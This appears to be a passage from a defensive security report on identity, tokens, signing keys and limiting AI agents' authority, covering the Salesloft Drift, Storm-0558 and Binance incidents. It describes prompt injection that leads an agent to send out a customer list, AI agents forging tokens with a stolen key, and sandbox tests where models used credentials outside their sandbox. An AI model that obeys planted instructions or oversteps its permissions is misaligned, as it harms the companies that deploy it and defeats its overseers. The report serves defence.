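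Binding is still useful because it keeps the attacker on one machine. The agents at Hugging Face would have gained much less from sharing bound tokens, because every request would have had to go through the compromised machine that held the key. The attacker would lose access when somebody switched that machine off or isolated it, and security software on it would have more chances to detect the attack. For the most sensitive actions, a company can require a touch on a security key. Malware can't supply that touch, although it may trick the employee into approving the attacker's action with one.

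### How renewal weakens short lifetimes

The number of actions a thief can take with a stolen token is the thief's hourly rate multiplied by the hours the token keeps working. At 350 actions an hour, slightly above the agents' average on their busiest day at Hugging Face, a one-hour token allows about 350 actions and a five-minute token about 29. These maximums apply to a token stolen as soon as it is issued. A token stolen at a random point in its life allows half as many on average.

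| Stolen token | Time available | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour token | 24 hours | 8,400 |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 350 |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 29 |
| Five-minute token that the thief can renew for eight hours | 8 hours | 2,800 |
| Five-minute token used at twelve times the rate | 5 minutes | 350 |

The fourth row shows what usually happens when an intruder controls the program that holds the token. The program is allowed to get new tokens, so the intruder collects 96 of them in eight hours and isn't restricted by the limit. Stealing a refresh token has the same effect. How long the intruder keeps access then depends on how quickly the company can stop the renewals, whatever lifetime it has set for each token.

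As the last row shows, an attacker with enough computing power can add agents until they finish the same work in a twelfth of the time, because many agents can use the same bearer token at once. A limit on requests per token would prevent this speedup, provided the attacker can't obtain more tokens.

The arithmetic also gives every action equal weight, but an attacker may need only one, as with the connector credential at Hugging Face. A service can reduce this risk by limiting how many records one request can return and requiring separate approval for bulk exports.

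Short lifetimes also increase the load on the authorisation server and make programs more dependent on it. If 10,000 programs each hold a five-minute token, the server has to issue about 33 tokens a second, compared with about three a second for one-hour tokens. If it fails for five minutes, all the tokens expire and every program stops. Five minutes makes sense for tokens that open a secret store or change permissions, while an hour may be short enough for a service that only reads the canteen menu.

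### Recovering a lost account

Employees lose phones and forget passwords, so every company has a way to restore access to someone who can't log in. An attacker who gets through that process receives new credentials and may lock out the real owner. Passkeys offer little protection if the help desk will replace them for anyone who sounds convincing.

Microsoft says attackers already use AI to impersonate people, request IT support and reset passwords. Rajagopalan, an engineer at a vendor, cites 2025 research in which people correctly identified AI-generated audio only about 60% of the time. The figure is second-hand, and results like this depend on the recordings, but it suggests that a familiar voice is very weak evidence of identity.

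Attackers don't necessarily need a synthetic voice. ISACA's article describes a breach that the US broadband company Charter disclosed in May 2026. Attackers allegedly used phone calls to compromise an employee's Microsoft account, and then took about 40 million customer records. The article doesn't say that they used AI. AI lets attackers imitate a particular colleague and call many help desks at once.

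For accounts that use two factors, NIST permits three ways back in:

- The user supplies two recovery codes obtained by different methods. One may be a code the user saved earlier, and another a code sent to the user or to a trusted contact.
- The user supplies one recovery code and logs in with an authenticator that still works.
- The user repeats the original identity check.

None of these methods lets a help desk restore an account just because the caller sounds like its owner. Codes sent by text message expire after ten minutes, and emailed codes expire after 24 hours. NIST also recommends checking whether a phone number used in an identity check has recently moved to a new device, since criminals sometimes persuade phone companies to transfer a victim's number.

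The two codes protect the account only if one theft can't expose both. If an employee keeps a saved code in the mailbox that receives the emailed code, anyone who breaks into that mailbox gets both. The third option, when done remotely, has the same weaknesses as remote enrolment, including forged video, so it is much safer in person.

The best protection is to make account recovery rare. NIST recommends that users have at least two means of authentication from the start, so that someone who loses one security key can log in with the other. Administrators who lose both should have to appear in person. For other staff, the company can delay sensitive actions, such as changing bank details, until a day after recovery. This gives the account's owner time to read the notice that NIST requires after every recovery.

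### Revoking credentials, and the Salesloft Drift thefts

NIST tells providers to assume that someone else has a lost authenticator and to invalidate it promptly. It judges that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually does more harm than invalidating a good one by mistake. But the thief may still be logged in after the authenticator is invalidated. NIST's *Session Management* explains that sessions at the identity provider and at each application end separately, and that access and refresh tokens can outlast all of them. The company therefore has to end each session and revoke each refresh token. Signals between systems can speed this up, but a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept an access token until it expires.

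Revoking tokens is even harder when another company holds them. In August 2025, an intruder used tokens stolen from a supplier, Salesloft, to get into its customers' systems. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and often connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. No published account cited here attributes the thefts to an autonomous attacker, but such an attacker could have used the tokens in the same way.

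The Record reports that the intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, from March to June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes that step to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. CyberScoop noted, however, that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got from GitHub to Drift's cloud environment.

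From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SpecterOps points out that each customer had extended its trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way. A map like the one described in the previous section would have shown an arrow from Drift to every customer's Salesforce system.

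Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days learning how the data was organised. On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even a token that expired after five minutes would have lasted long enough. The intruder then deleted the export job to hide the export.

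On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which ended the access those tokens gave. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim only on 23 August, six days after the theft. It then disabled the Drift account, removed Salesloft's software, disconnected every outside application from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets.

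Cloudflare also had to search the stolen text, because customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. It found 104 of its own API tokens there and replaced them all, but saw no sign of misuse. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder searched stolen data for such secrets, including cloud access keys and passwords. Revoking the Drift tokens didn't disable those keys. Each victim had to find its own exposed keys, and Cloudflare didn't start its full investigation until eight days after the export.

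On 28 August, Google found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. A company could do this quickly only if it already had a list of what it had connected to Drift.

Narrower permissions and network restrictions would have reduced the damage. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which probably didn't require permission to export every support case. Salesforce could also have accepted the tokens only from Drift's network addresses. A strict rule would probably have blocked the export, which came from a different hosting company than the earlier logins. Sender-constrained tokens, which require a private key to use, would have helped only if Drift had kept the keys in hardware. Even then, an intruder inside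 Drift's cloud might have been able to use the keys there.

Cloudflare now replaces its integrations' secrets every week. The intruder waited about four and a half days between the first login and the export, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two. But an intruder who still had access to Drift's cloud could have taken the new secret.

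## Protecting the identity provider and its signing keys

Someone who steals the identity provider's signing key can make new tokens for any user at any time, whereas a stolen token only lets the thief act as one user until it expires or the company revokes it. Passkeys and careful enrolment don't help, because a thief with the key skips the login. A device check at the gateway may still stop the thief, unless the gateway gets its information about the device from a token signed with the same key.

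The identity provider is the most trusted component of a zero trust network. A company can limit the payroll application to payroll records, but every application has to rely on the identity provider to identify who is making a request. An intruder with administrator control of the provider can impersonate users without its signing key by resetting a password, adding a security key to somebody else's account, or setting the provider to accept logins from another organisation.

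### How a service should check a token

The identity provider publishes its public keys at a fixed web address, and each service that relies on the provider keeps a copy. When the payroll application receives a token, it should make five checks:

1. It verifies the **signature**, using a key from the provider's published list and an algorithm it expects. Without this check, anyone could write a token. Some older software made a similar mistake by accepting tokens labelled as unsigned.
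2. It checks that the **issuer** is the company's own provider and that the key belongs to that issuer. Otherwise, a token signed with any key on the list would work.
3. It checks that the **audience**, the service the token is for, is the payroll application. Otherwise, a token for the canteen menu would open payroll, and an intruder in the canteen application could reuse every token it received.
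4. It checks the **tenant**. Cloud providers serve many companies from one system, and a tenant is one customer's separate part of it. Without this check, an administrator at another customer might create a user with a matching name and log in as that person.
5. It checks the **expiry** time. Otherwise, a token from last year's log would still work.

The application must then decide whether this user may do what they are asking to do.

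Ordinary use never reveals a missing check, because genuine tokens pass with or without it. The company has to test that each application refuses tokens that are wrong in just one way, using one token for each check. For 120 applications and five checks, that makes 600 tests, which a script can run overnight. It also helps if all applications use the same well-maintained library for these checks, but a mistake in the library then affects all of them, so the company should repeat the tests after every update.

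### Three failures that needed no AI

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the US company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it. The White House later said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

At some of these organisations, the intruders took over the server that handled logins and stole its signing key. They used the key to forge SAML assertions, which are signed login statements in an older format, and used those to read email in the cloud. The signatures were valid, so the cloud service accepted the assertions as if the organisation's own identity provider had issued them. In other cases, the intruders changed the federation settings so that the cloud service accepted assertions signed with their own key.

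The 2023 theft of US government email involved a stolen key and a missing check. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese state, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The group used the key to forge tokens and got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

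Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process led to a major cloud outage. Staff received no automatic alert about the key's age.

A consumer key should not have given access to government email. At customers' request, Microsoft had started publishing the keys for its consumer and business systems in one list. It had not adequately updated the software developers used to tell them apart, so its business email service accepted valid signatures made with consumer keys.

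The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, but Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. The company investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, it named a crash dump, a copy of a system's memory saved after a failure, as the most probable source, but later admitted that it had found no dump containing the key. So nobody can say which storage control would have prevented the theft, but a proper issuer check would have confined the stolen key to consumer accounts.

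The third failure was a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for businesses, and involved no stolen key. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found it in July 2025. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when they called one another. An older interface, Azure AD Graph, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema explains that an attacker could have done anything a global administrator can do in another customer's tenant, including creating identities and giving them any permission.

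MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema reported it on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it three days later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability*. Expert Insights' *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants* reports no sign that anyone had exploited it, but this is weak reassurance because an attack would have left no trace, according to SecurityWeek.

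### What AI makes cheaper

Each case required either a key or a flaw that the defenders didn't know about. Much of the remaining work was patient searching, which current models do well.

| Part of the work | What current models change | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and code to find where keys are | Much cheaper | The attacker needs access to the documents |
| Getting from a foothold to the system that holds the key | Much cheaper in unattended networks | A security team that notices and responds |
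| Trying tokens on many services to find a missing check | Much cheaper | Services that make every check and log refusals |
| Finding an unknown flaw in the provider itself | Probably cheaper, but nobody has measured by how much | The provider's code is usually secret |
| Copying a key out of secure hardware | Little | The hardware doesn't release the key |
| Forging a token with a stolen key | Almost nothing, because it was already easy | Quick replacement of the key |

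In 2021, Storm-0558 searched Microsoft's internal documents by hand for information about identity systems. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group might have discovered by trial and error that consumer signing keys gave access to business email. An AI system could do both faster and on many targets at once.

AI agents have already carried out a smaller attack of this kind by forging tokens with Hugging Face's signing key. A major cloud identity provider is a much harder target. AISI's Zero Energy range had no such provider, so the success rates measured there don't apply to attacks on one. CISA marked the Entra flaw as one that attackers could automate, so an attacker who found it first could have used it on many tenants with ordinary software.

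### Protecting the key and the provider

Companies should keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that creates the private key internally and signs on request but never releases it. An intruder who controls the provider's software can still request signatures but can't copy the key. Once the company removes the intruder, the only remaining danger is tokens the module has already signed. The intruder may have set those to expire years later, so services should refuse any token whose lifetime exceeds the company's limit.

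The module does not protect the key if someone exported a copy during a migration or left one in a backup. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo puts protecting signing keys first among the steps a business can take. He advises companies to make sure that no copies end up in unsecured storage and to destroy keys that are no longer in use.

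Each key should also cover as little as possible. A company can use separate keys for employees, customers and test systems, and have each service accept only the one it needs. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends such limits to US agencies and their cloud providers. The draft also bases the recommended lifetime of a key partly on whether it serves more than one tenant. Separate keys help less if they are all kept in one store under the same administrators, because an intruder who takes over the store gets every key.

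Regular replacement limits how long a thief can use a copied key. If the company replaces its key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment has 45 days on average. Storm-0558 used a key that was about seven years old. Replacement should be automatic, with an alert for any key past its retirement date, and it works as follows:

1. The provider publishes the new public key beside the old one and waits for every service to fetch it.
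2. It starts signing with the new key.
3. When the last token signed with the old key has expired, it removes the old public key from the list and destroys the private key.

Suppose services fetch the list once a day and tokens last an hour. The provider must then wait about 25 hours before removing the old key, and some services may accept that key for another 24 hours. That delay is acceptable for a routine change but much too slow after a theft, so the company also needs a way to make every service fetch the list immediately.

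Administrators should manage the provider from separate devices that they don't use for email or browsing. In 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. The group probably controlled the engineer's device before the purchase, and Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials. A separate device is only as safe as the system that installs software on it, so administrators should protect that system as carefully as the provider. They should give the same protection to the provider's backups and any server that copies accounts into the provider.

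Changes to federation should need approval from two people, because a single setting can do as much harm as a stolen key. Anyone who can add a partner or replace a partner's certificate can decide whose signatures the company accepts, as the SolarWinds intruders did. The second person should use a different device and compare the new certificate's fingerprint with one obtained directly from the partner. Adding administrators or signing keys should also need two people's approval, and no administrator should be able to turn off these requirements alone.

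Old protocols need a planned removal date. Microsoft was already retiring Azure AD Graph when Mollema found that it lacked a proper tenant check. Other old protocols accept a password without a second factor. The company can log which programs still use each protocol, move them to a newer one, block the old one for a trial period, and then remove it. Only the provider can remove an interface inside a cloud service, so customers should ask for the removal date.

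An administrator of the identity provider may be able to delete its logs, so the company should copy them immediately to storage that those administrators can't change. The State Department noticed the Storm-0558 intrusion before Microsoft did, using a rule the department's staff had written for a log of mailbox access. At the time, Microsoft offered that log only with a premium licence. Microsoft normally kept its own logs for 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the first recorded access on 15 May.

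Services should also log an identifier for each token they accept, so that it can be checked against the provider's record of issued tokens. If the provider has no record of issuing a token, somebody probably forged it. This check can reveal the use of a stolen signing key, which otherwise looks like ordinary logins, but it won't reveal an intruder who gets the provider to issue tokens normally.

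### Recovering when the provider can't be trusted

If an intruder has had administrator control of the identity provider, or may have copied its signing key, the company can no longer trust any login. Staff probably reach their email, chat and incident records through the same provider, so the intruder may be reading the recovery plan as staff write it. The company needs to prepare a few clean laptops, a way to talk that doesn't depend on its own logins, and a printed list of contacts.

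The company also needs emergency accounts. Two should be at the identity provider and work even if federation and normal login have failed. Their security keys should be kept in separate safes, and any use should raise an alarm. The company also needs local administrator accounts on the systems it would rebuild from, such as backups, network gateways and the hardware that holds its keys. All these accounts bypass normal controls, so there should be few of them, and staff should test them several times a year.

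Recovery should then follow this order:

1. **Contain the damage.** Staff block administration of the provider except from the clean laptops. The most sensitive services stop accepting its tokens, and investigators copy logs and disks.
2. **Rebuild the provider.** Staff install it on clean machines and compare its administrators, federation links and application permissions with a copy from before the intrusion. They remove anything that nobody can explain.
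3. **Replace what controls the keys.** This means the administrators' credentials first, then access to the hardware module and secret store. If the intruder reached the company's certificate authority, staff replace that too.
4. **Replace the signing key.** Every service removes the old public key, including any stored copy.
5. **End all sessions and revoke all refresh tokens.**
6. **Replace other credentials.** Staff start with service accounts and people who can change other people's access.
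7. **Restore the federation links**, one at a time.

The order matters because an intruder who still administers the provider can use any new signing key and may be able to copy it. Some systems also need the key replaced twice. Active Directory, for example, keeps accepting the previous version of the key that protects its login tickets, so a stolen key still works after one replacement. Cached data can also keep stolen credentials working. In June 2023, Microsoft had to clear caches in several systems to invalidate all the credentials derived from its stolen key.

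To restore a federation link, the company gives the partner its new certificate. The partner confirms the fingerprint by calling a number it already had on file, and removes the old certificate. Both sides then check that the partner's system rejects a token signed with the old key. The partner should also review every login it accepted from the company during the intrusion, since the intruder may have created accounts there. If the company has 40 partners and each link takes an hour and a half, restoring them all takes 60 hours of work, so the company should decide beforehand which links to restore first.

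A company that rents its identity provider can't do all of this itself. Only Microsoft could withdraw the 2016 key or identify most of the victims. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the usual division of work, in which the cloud provider secures the issuing and signing of tokens, while the customer manages its own settings, secrets and response to incidents. Customers should therefore ask how long signing keys last, which other customers share them, and how soon the provider would report a theft.

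The customer can also keep a separate login for a few of its most critical systems, above all its backups, so that an intruder with forged tokens can't delete the backups as well. The customer then has another login system to maintain and protect.

### How urgent the cryptographic findings of 2026 are

All these measures assume that nobody can calculate a private key from the matching public key. Anyone can download the provider's public key, so an attacker who could calculate the private key from it would not need to break into the hardware module. In late 2026, results from AI companies raised doubts about how long this assumption will hold.

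A company that still has 1024-bit RSA keys should replace them now, before any others. RSA is secure only if it is hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers factored an 829-bit number in 2020, which leaves 1024-bit keys with little margin. US standards have not allowed new signatures with 1024-bit keys since 2014.

Anthropic's results on lattices need less immediate action. Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Lattice problems are the basis of the main standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. These standards include ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

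In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current post-quantum standards than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to these standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to speed up the move.

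The recent calls for a faster switch also rest on separate, unpublished findings. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

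Nobody has said officially which systems the findings affect. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, was briefed on them and advised people to assume they affect anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of signature in use today (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That assumption is sensible for planning, but it doesn't show how expensive an attack would be. The NSA still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap, so it probably doesn't expect large RSA keys to fail immediately. Experts also said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

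For most companies, a stolen key or a missing check is much more likely than broken cryptography. Neither the SolarWinds intruders nor Mollema broke any cryptography, and nothing suggests that Storm-0558 did. A company that doesn't know where its signing key is stored should find out before it worries about the strength of the algorithm.

The move to post-quantum cryptography will take years. An executive order in June 2026 requires US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. NIST's transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

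Encryption usually comes first, because the NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read later. That traffic may contain passwords and API keys, which will still work if nobody has changed them by then. Signatures carry less of this risk because an attacker can't forge a login until the signing key is broken. But a root certificate or a key built into a device can stay in use for decades, and the company may have to replace the device to change a built-in key.

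ML-DSA signatures can also make tokens too large for web servers to accept. A 2,048-bit RSA signature takes 256 bytes, while one at ML-DSA's highest security level takes 4,627, or about 6,200 once encoded as text. Many web servers reject request headers longer than about 8,000 bytes. Following the panel's advice to choose the highest level each application can support may therefore mean using a lower level for tokens or changing the servers.

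### An inventory of keys and certificates

R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's six steps for the post-quantum transition begin with a cryptographic inventory. The same inventory also helps protect against key theft. For each signing key and certificate, it should record the owner, the algorithm and key length, the creation and retirement dates, where the private key is stored, and which services accept the key or certificate. It should also include partners' keys, because a forger could use a weak one to enter the company's systems.

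Staff can collect much of this from the provider's published key list, each application's settings and the company's certificate authority. They should also look for keys that nobody signs with any more but that services still accept, like the one Storm-0558 used.

| What the inventory turns up | What to do |
|---|---|
| A retired key that a service still accepts | Remove it now and destroy the private key |
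| Any 1024-bit RSA key, including a partner's | Replace it or stop accepting it now |
| A signing key stored in an ordinary file | Create a new one in hardware; moving the old one leaves possible copies |
| Encryption that protects long-lived secrets in transit | Move to post-quantum key exchange first |
| A root certificate or a key built into a device | Plan its replacement now, and require post-quantum support in new purchases |
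| A current token-signing key in hardware | Keep replacing it on schedule, and change the algorithm when every service supports the new one |

The list should also record how long each replacement takes. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to change algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. A company can measure its own agility by rehearsing an emergency replacement of the signing key and timing how long it takes until every service rejects the old key. The rehearsal will probably reveal an application with the old key written into its code, which is much easier to fix before an intruder has a copy of the key.

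## Giving AI agents their own limited authority

An AI agent that a company has deployed can log in with its own valid credential, call a service it is supposed to call, and still do something nobody asked for. Unlike an intruder who forges a token, it doesn't have to impersonate anyone.

Zero trust's checks work fairly well for ordinary software because it tends to repeat the same few tasks, as a payroll program does every month. An AI agent decides what to do next partly from the text it reads, so its behaviour can change from one document to the next while its identity and permissions stay the same. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) wrote in a newspaper column that a company must therefore also check that it has permitted the agent's task, even when the agent's login is valid.

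### Three causes of misuse

**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an AI model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In Lee's example, an agent summarising a business partner's document reads a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream. Databases had a similar problem until programmers began to send commands and data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.

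Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which makes the attack fail more often. But an attacker can keep sending variations, and even if each has only a 1% chance of working, one will probably work after enough tries. The same is true of trying many routes into a network.

Excess permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. An agent that searches everything its user can open may follow its instructions and still put a confidential salary figure into a report for the whole department, because no rule prevents it.

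**Exceeding the task** means that the agent itself chooses to get around an obstacle, such as a file it can't open, in a way its user never approved. Anthropic measured a similar behavior by counting how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, the model that attacked a real software project during AISI's July test.

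The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but a company can't use either figure to predict how its own agents will behave, since the weakened sandbox made escape easier. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a rate far below 3% would matter to a company whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day.

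Better training can make an agent less likely to be fooled or to overreach, but it doesn't fix permissions that are too wide. Narrow permissions limit the damage in all three cases, though they don't stop an agent from being fooled or overreaching.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by going through one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account that Binance published on 3 November.

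In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download a job "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malicious code that the computer's security software didn't detect. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. One machine held a token with permission to deploy containers. On 29 October, the attackers used that token from the other engineer's machine, deployed a container and started the theft. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left the wallets within four minutes.

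Binance has not explained how the attackers used the AI tool or what the tool was permitted to do, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three causes applied. None of them may have applied if the tool only carried out requests the engineer's account was authorized to make. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it found the old controls inadequate.

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI that the attackers could use. Segal says the other steps were classic, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and that "None of it required a model." Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record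 $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Lee thought the attackers had probably used an AI hacking tool because Binance was such a hard target, but Lee was writing the day before Binance described the fake interview.

The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) goes further and attributes the hack to staff "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI. In Binance's account, as Muncaster reports it, the engineer ran a stranger's code on a work computer, which is a different mistake. Segal's reading fits the published facts best. The attackers may well have used AI to prepare, but the attack as described did not require it.

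The theft is therefore weak evidence about autonomous attackers. It is better evidence about internal tools, because an engineer outside the wallet team had access to a tool that helped an intruder reach the wallet team's computers. On the kind of map described earlier, that tool should have appeared as a principal with arrows to those computers.

### A separate identity and a named owner

Companies often let an agent use its user's login or a shared service account, neither of which identifies the agent. When an agent uses an employee's login, logs attribute its actions to the employee, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the employee's. A shared account also gives each agent the permissions of all the others, as it does with ordinary services.

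Each agent should have its own identity, and each run of the agent should have its own number in the logs. A workload identity can prove which program is running, but the same program behaves differently with another model or other instructions. The company should therefore also record the model and instruction versions and review the agent's permissions when either changes.

Each agent also needs a named human owner, who is often not the person using it. The owner decides what the agent is for, approves its permissions, receives alerts about it and can switch it off. If the owner leaves the company, the agent should stop until someone else takes over. Otherwise it becomes another working account that nobody manages, like the forgotten scripts in the service inventory.

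### Recording both the user and the agent

When an agent acts for an employee, the service receiving the agent's request should be able to identify both. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the standard described earlier for chains of services, allows two kinds of token. With impersonation, the new token names only the employee, so the service can't detect that an agent is calling. With delegation, the token names the employee as its subject and the agent as the "actor", the party using the employee's authority.

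Delegation lets the service apply stricter rules to the agent than to the employee. For example, a manager might be allowed to approve payments, while an agent acting for that manager is allowed only to prepare them. Delegation also lets investigators distinguish the manager's actions from the agent's.

The standard defines how to request such a token and how to write the two names in it, but lets the authorisation server decide what the token allows. A company can therefore use token exchange correctly and still give an agent all of its user's access.

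### One task that needs three resources

Suppose a finance employee has access to 200 resources. The department's invoice agent has access to 40, including 32 that the employee can also access. The employee asks the agent to check one supplier's invoice. The agent has to read the invoice and the matching purchase order and add a note to the payment record, so the task needs three resources.

| What the agent works with | Resources within reach | Not needed for the task |
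|---|---|---|
| The employee's token | 200 | 197 |
| The agent's own account | 40 | 37, including 8 that the employee may not use |
| The overlap of both sets of rights | 32 | 29 |
| A grant for this task | 3 | 0 |

The employee's token gives the agent access to many systems unrelated to invoices. If the supplier has hidden an instruction in the invoice, the agent may carry it out in any of those systems.

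The agent's own account is narrower, but using it makes the agent a confused deputy. The employee could ask the agent to open one of the eight resources that are off limits to the employee, and the service would allow it because the agent has permission. Limiting access to what both the employee and the agent are permitted to use prevents this, as it did for the payroll application, but the agent can still reach 29 resources that have nothing to do with the invoice.

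The task grant limits a hijacked agent to three resources, but the agent can still misuse them. The planted instruction might cause it to write that the invoice matches the order when it doesn't, and a colleague might then pay a false bill. Permissions can't prevent this, because writing the note is the agent's job. The company needs another check on the result, such as an ordinary program that compares the two amounts.

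The grant should specify actions as well as resources, so that the agent can read the purchase order but not change it, and it should expire when the task ends. Lee likewise recommends separate permissions for looking up and changing, and for drafting and sending.

The main difficulty is working out in advance which three resources a task needs. For common tasks, the agent's owner can write a template, such as "one invoice, its purchase order and its payment record", and the system fills in the numbers when the employee picks the invoice. Unusual tasks are harder. The employee can select the files. Alternatively, a second AI model can propose a grant, but the company then has to trust that model, as with Google's plan for judging agents' actions.

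Whoever grants an agent access should do so before the agent reads anything from outside. Once the agent has opened an invoice, the invoice's author may be behind any request for more access. The system should send such requests to a person or a strict policy for review, along with a record of what the agent had read.

Task grants take work to maintain, and templates that are too narrow will interrupt people until someone widens them. A company with many agents could first apply the overlap rule to all of them, since this doesn't require knowing their individual tasks, and then write templates for the agents that read outside text or can move money.

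### When one agent calls another

Suppose the invoice agent asks a purchasing agent to read purchase orders for it. The purchasing agent is allowed to use 60 resources, and the employee has access to 25 of them.

If the invoice agent forwards the employee's token, the purchasing agent can reach all 200 of the employee's resources. If the purchasing agent relies on its own account, it can reach 60, including 35 that the employee may not use. A safer chain gives it only the purchase order:

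1. The invoice agent holds a token for the three resources. It presents this token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that the purchasing agent can use to read the order.
2. The server checks that the employee, the invoice agent's grant and the purchasing agent's own rights all allow this. It issues a token for one resource and one action, valid for a few minutes.
3. The new token names the employee as the subject and the purchasing agent as the current actor. It also lists the invoice agent as an earlier actor.
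4. The purchasing system checks the token and returns the order.

The authorisation server has to ensure that no exchange adds authority, because the token exchange standard does not guarantee this. The standard also requires a service that receives the token to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information. A company that wants a rule such as "no agent that reads outside email may obtain contract data through another agent" therefore has to apply it at the authorisation server in the second step.

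Narrower tokens don't stop planted instructions from passing from one agent to another. If the purchase order contains one, the purchasing agent may include it in its answer to the invoice agent. Each agent should treat another agent's answer as outside text, even when both belong to the same company.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Many companies set an agent's limits in its instructions, for example by telling it never to email anyone outside the company. The model will usually follow such an instruction, but it receives the attacker's instructions in the same stream of text. Lee advises using system-level controls to restrict what data an agent can read and where it can send information, so that the damage stays small even if an attacker deceives the agent.

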